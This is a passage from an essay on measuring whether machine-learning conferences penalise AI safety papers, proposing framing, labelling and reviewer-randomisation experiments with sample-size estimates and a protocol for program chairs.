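| Explanation | Submissions | Acceptance rate | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences reject the work | Many | Low | Many |
| Authors don't submit it | Few | Could be ordinary | Many |
| The subfield is new | Few but rising | Could be ordinary | Few but rising |

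Someone could fill in the first two columns now from ICLR's public records by searching a few years of submissions for papers on AI control and model organisms and reading the results by hand. Nobody appears to have published such a count. More than one explanation could be true at once, since authors may stop submitting after a few rejections.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

To look for missing papers, an analyst could collect the preprints on safety and other fast-growing topics that appeared on arXiv in the months around ICLR's deadline, then check which ones ICLR received. *Who Pays for Open Review?* has already matched papers in the other direction, from ICLR 2026 submissions to preprints. If ICLR received 30% of the safety preprints and 40% of the others, safety authors would be submitting about 100 fewer papers per 1,000 preprints than other authors.

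Some of those 100 might have been submitted to NeurIPS or ICML and rejected, which outsiders can't see. The organisers could match those papers to submissions through OpenReview and publish only the totals. Even then, the count would miss work that appears only on a forum.

The same data could show which invented conference is closer to reality. If unsubmitted safety preprints get more early citations than submitted ones, the strong papers are probably going elsewhere. The citation count should stop before the conference announces its decisions, because acceptance brings publicity. Comparing abstracts would also help. If the unsubmitted preprints are mostly about unfamiliar problems and the submitted ones look like ordinary machine learning, authors may be submitting what they think reviewers will like.

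Workshop papers are easier to find. A public dataset, *ICML 2026*, lists papers from the main conference and its workshops with their authors and OpenReview links. An analyst could exclude workshop papers that a main conference had already accepted, wait two years, and count how many of the others had been accepted at one. If the share were lower for interpretability papers than for papers from workshops on other subjects, the analyst could check ICLR's records to see whether some of them had been submitted there and rejected. The analyst would still not know why the remaining papers went no further than the workshop.

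Only the authors can explain that, so the third thing to collect is a survey. It should sample authors from a list of preprints, not from a conference or a safety forum, and include people who work on other subjects. It should ask about a particular recent paper, because general questions invite general complaints:

- Where did you submit it, and in what order?
- If you didn't submit it to a main conference, what was the main reason?
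- What chance of acceptance did you think it had?
- Did you change its subject or framing to improve that chance?

The survey should list these reasons for holding back a paper separately: expected rejection because of its subject, expected rejection because of its quality or format, lack of time, a preference for another audience, and a company's refusal to approve publication. About 250 replies from safety authors would be enough to estimate a share of 20% to within 5 percentage points. If 20% of safety authors and 10% of other authors held back a paper because they expected rejection, the difference of 10 percentage points would be a first estimate of how much more often safety authors are deterred.

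Authors' predictions can help show whether they are deterred from submitting because they underestimate their chance of acceptance. If safety authors expect a 15% chance and 27% of similar papers are accepted, publishing the real rates might persuade more of them to submit. If their predictions are accurate, more information won't help. Authors should make these predictions before they receive a decision, since a recent rejection would affect their answers.

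People may not admit or remember that they reworded a paper to please reviewers. For papers with preprints from before the conference deadline, an analyst can compare the preprint's title and abstract with the submitted version and count how often safety language disappears. The same comparison for papers on other subjects would show how much rewording is normal.

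## Experiments that could isolate the effect of topic

Conference organisers can randomise how a paper's introduction motivates the work, what label the paper carries and who reviews it. These normally vary with the subject, and randomising them removes the confounders that matching can only partly deal with. Organisers can't randomise the subject itself, because changing it also changes the experiments, the related work and usually the authors, so reviewers would be judging a different paper.

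### Changing the label

An experiment on resubmissions is a good model. Some conferences ask authors to declare whether another venue has rejected their paper, and authors worry that this will bias reviewers. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 19 machine learning preprints and a group of volunteers, mostly master's and PhD students at five American universities. The volunteers knew that good reviews could earn them a place as ICML 2020 reviewers, but not that they were also in an experiment on bias.

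Each volunteer reviewed one paper, which had a short author checklist on its first page. For half the volunteers, chosen at random, the checklist covered only whether the authors had submitted code. For the other half, it also included a notice that NeurIPS had rejected the paper in 2019. Every paper had reviewers in both groups. The analysis used 133 reviews, 65 with the rejection notice and 68 without.

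For each paper, the researchers subtracted the average score without the notice from the average score with it, then averaged these differences over the 19 papers. A paper's quality affects both of its averages equally, so it cancels out. To get p-values, they shuffled each paper's reviewers between the two groups 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by as much as the real ones.

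| Rating | Scale | Effect of the notice | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1–10 | −0.78 | −1.30 to −0.24 | 0.036 |
| Quality | 1–5 | −0.46 | −0.69 to −0.23 | 0.005 |
| Clarity | 1–5 | −0.44 | −0.68 to −0.19 | 0.022 |
| Significance | 1–5 | −0.36 | −0.61 to −0.10 | 0.037 |
| Originality | 1–5 | −0.21 | −0.40 to −0.03 | 0.105 |

The p-values are more trustworthy than the intervals, which Stelmakh and colleagues warn may be inaccurate because each paper had few reviewers. They also caution that more experienced reviewers might react differently. Results from novices are still relevant, since roughly 35% of ICML 2020 reviewers were fairly junior and had nominated themselves.

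The result for clarity suggests that subscores are an unreliable guide to reviewers' motives. Reviewers who knew a paper had been rejected before gave it lower marks for clarity, even though an earlier rejection doesn't make a paper harder to follow. The mark for quality also fell more than the mark for significance. If reviewers dislike safety as a subject, they may likewise give safety papers lower marks for soundness, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the experiments were weak.

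Organisers could adapt the design to safety by randomising the primary area shown to reviewers instead of the rejection notice. For example, a paper on adversarial robustness could accurately be listed under either the area that includes safety or general deep learning. The organisers would have to assign reviewers before randomising the label, because a paper's area normally helps determine who reviews it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes a similar trial, which tests whether people judge an abstract differently if they think an AI wrote it. A label experiment would measure what reviewers assume when they see the word "safety", which is only part of how they respond to a safety paper.

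### One method, two introductions

A framing experiment changes more of the paper. Suppose a method uses a language model's internal activity to predict when its answer will be false. One introduction could present this as a way to catch models that deceive their users, and another as a way to score higher on question-answering tests by discarding bad answers. Both versions would have the same method, experiments and tables, and the organisers would randomly assign each reviewer to one of them.

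A 1977 experiment by Mahoney, which Stelmakh and colleagues summarise, came close to a framing experiment. Reviewers received manuscripts with the same experimental procedure but different results, and were much harsher when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. However, Mahoney varied the results, which are part of a paper's science, while a framing experiment would keep the science the same.

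Writing two equally good introductions is difficult. If the safety version is vaguer or makes bolder claims, reviewers may prefer the other version for that reason. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), which studies AI reviewers, instructs a language model to present a paper's evidence more favourably or more cautiously throughout the manuscript while preserving the quantitative facts. Those instructions could serve as a template. For human reviewers, the authors should write or approve both versions, and people who don't know the experiment's purpose should check that both are equally clear and ambitious.

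If reviewers gave lower scores to the version with the safety motivation, the motivation would be the cause, since nothing else differed. That wouldn't prove the reviewers were unfair, because the same experiments may support one claim better than the other. A test of question answering directly measures whether the method improves accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the method would catch a model that was trying to hide something. A reviewer could therefore reasonably give the safety version a lower score for soundness. The experiment could reduce this problem by using only papers whose results bear equally on both aims.

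Reviewers might also prefer better performance to any other aim. A third introduction, presenting the work as a way to save energy or help doctors, would test this. If it scored as badly as the safety version, reviewers would have no particular objection to safety.

A finding of no effect would also apply only to papers similar enough to ordinary machine learning that they could honestly be introduced as work on either safety or performance. A paper on controlling a model that works against its developers could not obviously be presented as performance work, and neither could a threat model without experiments. Reviewers' attitudes may matter most for papers like these.

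Some reviewers will also use language models for part of the reading. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers and found that 22.5% of those the conference had forbidden to use language models admitted to using one. A framing experiment would therefore partly measure how models respond to safety language, which matters to authors but differs from human prejudice.

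### Deceiving reviewers

In the resubmission experiment, the notice about NeurIPS didn't depend on a paper's real history. Carnegie Mellon's ethics board approved the study, and the researchers argued that secrecy was necessary because knowing the hypothesis could change how people reviewed. A framing experiment needs less deception because both introductions can be true, so the organisers would only have to conceal that another version exists.

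An experiment can harm its participants. Stelmakh and colleagues invited 32 of the 68 volunteers in the control group to review for ICML, but only 20 of the 65 who had seen the rejection notice. They had removed the numerical scores before choosing whom to invite, and a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.075). But if the notice made people write worse reviews, some of them missed an invitation because of it.

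Authors have more at stake at a real conference, where a less popular introduction could get their paper rejected. Organisers should therefore ask authors for permission and show the area chair both versions before the decision. Reviewers should know in advance that the conference runs experiments, and learn the details afterwards. ICML's 2026 trial is a partial precedent for asking permission. Authors could first insist on a policy that banned reviewers from using language models, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers. ICML then randomly assigned some reviewers to either that policy or one that allowed limited use.

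The trial ran during real reviewing, and the choice of policy made almost no difference to decisions: the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%.

### Changing the reviewer

Organisers can study the effect of reviewers without altering papers, because some conferences already assign reviewers partly at random. They do this to stop colluding researchers from being assigned one another's papers. The organisers cap the probability of each reviewer getting each paper, and software draws a random assignment within those limits. OpenReview has offered this method since 2021.

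Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, used this randomness to estimate what would have happened under other assignment rules. They gave each review a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of this reviewer getting this paper under the other rule}}{\text{probability under the actual rule}}.$$

Suppose a generalist had a 10% chance of being assigned a particular safety paper, but would have had a 50% chance under a rule that favoured generalists. When estimating the average under that rule, the generalist's review counts five times. Reviews that would have been less likely under that rule count less than once.

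They applied the method to a privacy workshop with 95 papers and to one stage of reviewing at AAAI 2022, a large AI conference. At that stage of AAAI, 3,145 reviewers handled 8,450 papers and the cap was 52%. At the workshop, giving more weight to the text similarity between a submission and the reviewer's own papers, and less to bids, led to reviewers who rated themselves as more expert. At AAAI, giving text similarity very little weight led to less expert reviewers. Randomising the assignment reduced expertise only slightly at both venues.

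Saveski and colleagues measured reviewers' expertise and confidence, not the scores they gave papers, and didn't separate the results by topic. But an organiser could apply the same formula to paper scores and compare a reviewer-assignment rule that favours safety specialists with one that favours generalists.

This works only if both kinds of reviewer had a real chance of being assigned the papers. The data contain no information about reviewer-paper pairings that were impossible under the actual assignment rule. Saveski and colleagues first filled in the worst and best possible values for such pairings, but at AAAI this gave ranges too wide to be useful, so they had to assume that similar pairings produce similar reviews.

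The experiment also needs a comparison group of papers on other subjects, because specialists in any subject may score papers in their own area higher or lower than generalists do. Suppose generalists score safety papers 0.4 points lower than safety specialists do, and score papers on other subjects 0.3 points lower than specialists in those subjects do. Then only 0.1 points of the difference is specific to safety. Comparing generalists' and specialists' scores would also show how much a safety paper's chances of acceptance depend on who reviews it.

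### A new matching rule at ACL 2023

The Association for Computational Linguistics changed how it matched reviewers to papers for its 2023 conference, ACL, partly to help unusual kinds of work (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023, *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*). The program chairs worried that a reviewer who doesn't recognise a type of contribution may mark it down or expect the wrong things of it, such as experiments in a position paper. Authors described their papers by area, language and 11 types of contribution, and reviewers listed what they were willing to review. An algorithm then looked for reviewers who matched on as many of these as possible. About 85% of reviews came from someone who matched on at least one contribution type.

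Among the 3,847 papers that went through full review and received a decision, 46.9% were accepted, either to the main conference or to Findings, a companion publication. The rates for some of the types were as follows (a paper could have several types):

| Type of contribution | Share of papers | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of earlier work | 2.1% | 66% |
| Theory | 3.8% | 57% |
| Software and pre-trained models | 12.1% | 57% |
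| Position papers | 2.6% | 54% |
| Interpretability | 25.3% | 52% |
| Efficiency | 9.6% | 50% |
| Engineering experiments | 61.5% | 47% |
| Surveys | 1.6% | 44% |

Unusual work mostly did at least as well as the engineering experiments that dominate the field. This is encouraging for safety researchers who write unusual papers, but it doesn't show that the new rule helped. The chairs give no acceptance rates by type for earlier years, and they say they can't separate the effect of matching from a growing interest in unusual work. Some groups were also small, such as reproductions, where the 66% comes from about 80 papers and has a margin of error of about 10 points.

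A comparison with 2022 wouldn't have isolated the effect of the matching rule either, because in 2023 ACL also replaced the overall score with separate scores for soundness and excitement, and let authors flag problems with their reviews. To isolate it, the chairs would have had to apply the rule to a random half of the papers.

Short papers are the clearest example of a paper type with historically low acceptance rates. ACL warned reviewers about the problem, gave short papers their own definition of soundness and asked senior area chairs to consider them separately, with their own acceptance targets. The main conference still accepted only 16.5% of them, compared with 23.5% of long papers. Rogers and colleagues attribute this mainly to lower reviewer scores. Merely reminding reviewers to be fair to safety papers might likewise fail to close any gap in acceptance rates.

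### ICLR's relabelled safety area

A natural experiment is a change that happens for other reasons but affects one group and not another, much as a deliberate experiment would. ICLR's relabelling of its safety area, which put "alignment" first by 2026, looks like a candidate. An analyst could calculate

$$(\text{safety area after} - \text{safety area before}) - (\text{other areas after} - \text{other areas before}),$$

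where each term is an acceptance rate. Subtracting the change in other areas removes anything that affected the whole conference equally. What remains is the effect of the label, provided that the safety area would otherwise have changed in step with the others.

That assumption is hard to believe, because authors see the labels before they choose one. Suppose ICLR always accepts 36% of alignment papers and 30% of the area's other papers, and the new wording raises alignment papers from 30% to 60% of the area's submissions. The area's acceptance rate then rises from 31.8% to 33.6%, even though reviewers treat every paper as before.

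An analyst could avoid this by using the same classifier, instead of the labels, to find safety papers in both years, but the papers have also changed. ICLR's reviewed submissions more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, so many of the later papers come from a different mix of authors and problems, and different people reviewed them. Even areas that kept their names changed by different amounts. Xu and colleagues estimated the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance in the 14 areas with data for all three years, and found that it fell by between 0.33 and 1.09 points. A change of several percentage points in the safety area's acceptance rate could easily have nothing to do with its name.

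ICLR could test relabelling experimentally by showing a random half of authors a list of areas with a separate entry for AI safety. It would then compare all the safety papers in the two halves, including those whose authors chose another area. Authors would still choose their own labels, but from a randomly assigned list.

### How many papers an experiment needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. If they test at the 5% level and divide papers equally between two arms, the number of papers in each arm is about

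$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference they want to detect and $V$ measures how much outcomes vary between papers. For acceptance, $V = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the usual acceptance rate. For scores, $V$ is the square of the standard deviation. The table assumes an acceptance rate of 30% and a standard deviation of 1.15 points for papers' average scores.

| Difference to detect | Papers per arm |
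|---|---|
| 10 points in acceptance rate | 330 |
| 5 points in acceptance rate | 1,300 |
| 2 points in acceptance rate | 8,200 |
| 0.5 points in average score | 80 |
| 0.2 points in average score | 520 |
| 0.1 points in average score | 2,100 |

For most experiments, review scores are a better outcome to measure than acceptance because they require fewer papers. A score penalty of 0.2 lowers a borderline paper's chance of acceptance by about 7 percentage points, since ICLR's pooled acceptance rate rises by about 18 percentage points between average scores of 5.0 and 5.5. Detecting that penalty in scores takes 1,040 papers in total, whereas detecting a fall of 5 percentage points in acceptance takes 2,600.

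Showing the two versions of each paper to different reviewers is even more efficient, because differences in quality between papers cancel out. If the scores that different reviewers give the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5, and two reviewers see each version, about 440 papers are enough to detect an effect of 0.2.

Recruiting volunteers outside a conference would be a poor way to look for an effect as small as 0.2 points. The p-value in the resubmission experiment implies that a study of the same size would have 80% power only for effects of about one point or more, so detecting 0.2 points would take roughly 3,600 volunteers.

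Reviewers who skim the introduction make every experiment less sensitive. If a fifth of all reviewers never notice the framing, an effect of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16, and the experiment needs about 56% more papers to detect it.

### A protocol for program chairs

Program chairs could run the reviewer and framing experiments together at a conference the size of ICLR 2026. They have the rejected papers, the assignment probabilities and the scores from before the discussion, and outsiders lack much of this data. They should publish the plan before submissions open, so that nobody can choose how to define safety or which outcome to measure after seeing the results.

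1. **Define safety papers.** Fix the definition, then classify the submitted titles and abstracts before review with one language model and prompt, and have people check a random sample of both groups.
2. **Choose a comparison group.** Pair each safety paper with a paper on another subject that has the same type of contribution and similarly experienced authors. If 8% of submissions are about safety, this gives about 1,500 pairs.
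3. **Randomise reviewers.** Give each paper one reviewer drawn at random from specialists in its subject and one from generalists who know its methods but haven't published on the subject. Fill the remaining places as usual, and record every assignment probability.
4. **Run the framing experiment with volunteers.** Recruit about 440 papers whose authors agree to write a safety introduction and a performance introduction. Leave out papers with public preprints, since reviewers might find the other version. Assign the reviewers before showing them either version, and collect their scores before they can talk to one another. Then show everyone both versions and let the discussion continue.
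5. **Name one main result.** This should be the difference between generalists' and specialists' initial overall scores for safety papers, minus the same difference for the comparison papers. Treat the framing effect, the subscores and the acceptance rates as secondary.
6. **Decide in advance what each result would mean.** If generalists turn out to be harsher on safety papers in particular, for example, the next conference could guarantee each safety paper a specialist.
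7. **Let outsiders do the analysis.** Give the data to analysts who have no safety papers under review, under a confidentiality agreement. Publish the results whatever they are, together with the acceptance rates by area and score that Xu and colleagues have asked for.

With 1,500 pairs and the same variation between reviewers as above, the main comparison would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.22 points, with a margin of error of about 0.15 points. An estimate near zero would therefore rule out generalists scoring safety papers 0.2 points more harshly than papers on other unfamiliar subjects. It would not rule out a penalty that specialists and generalists both apply. Only the framing experiment could detect that, and only for papers whose introductions can honestly be written in two ways.
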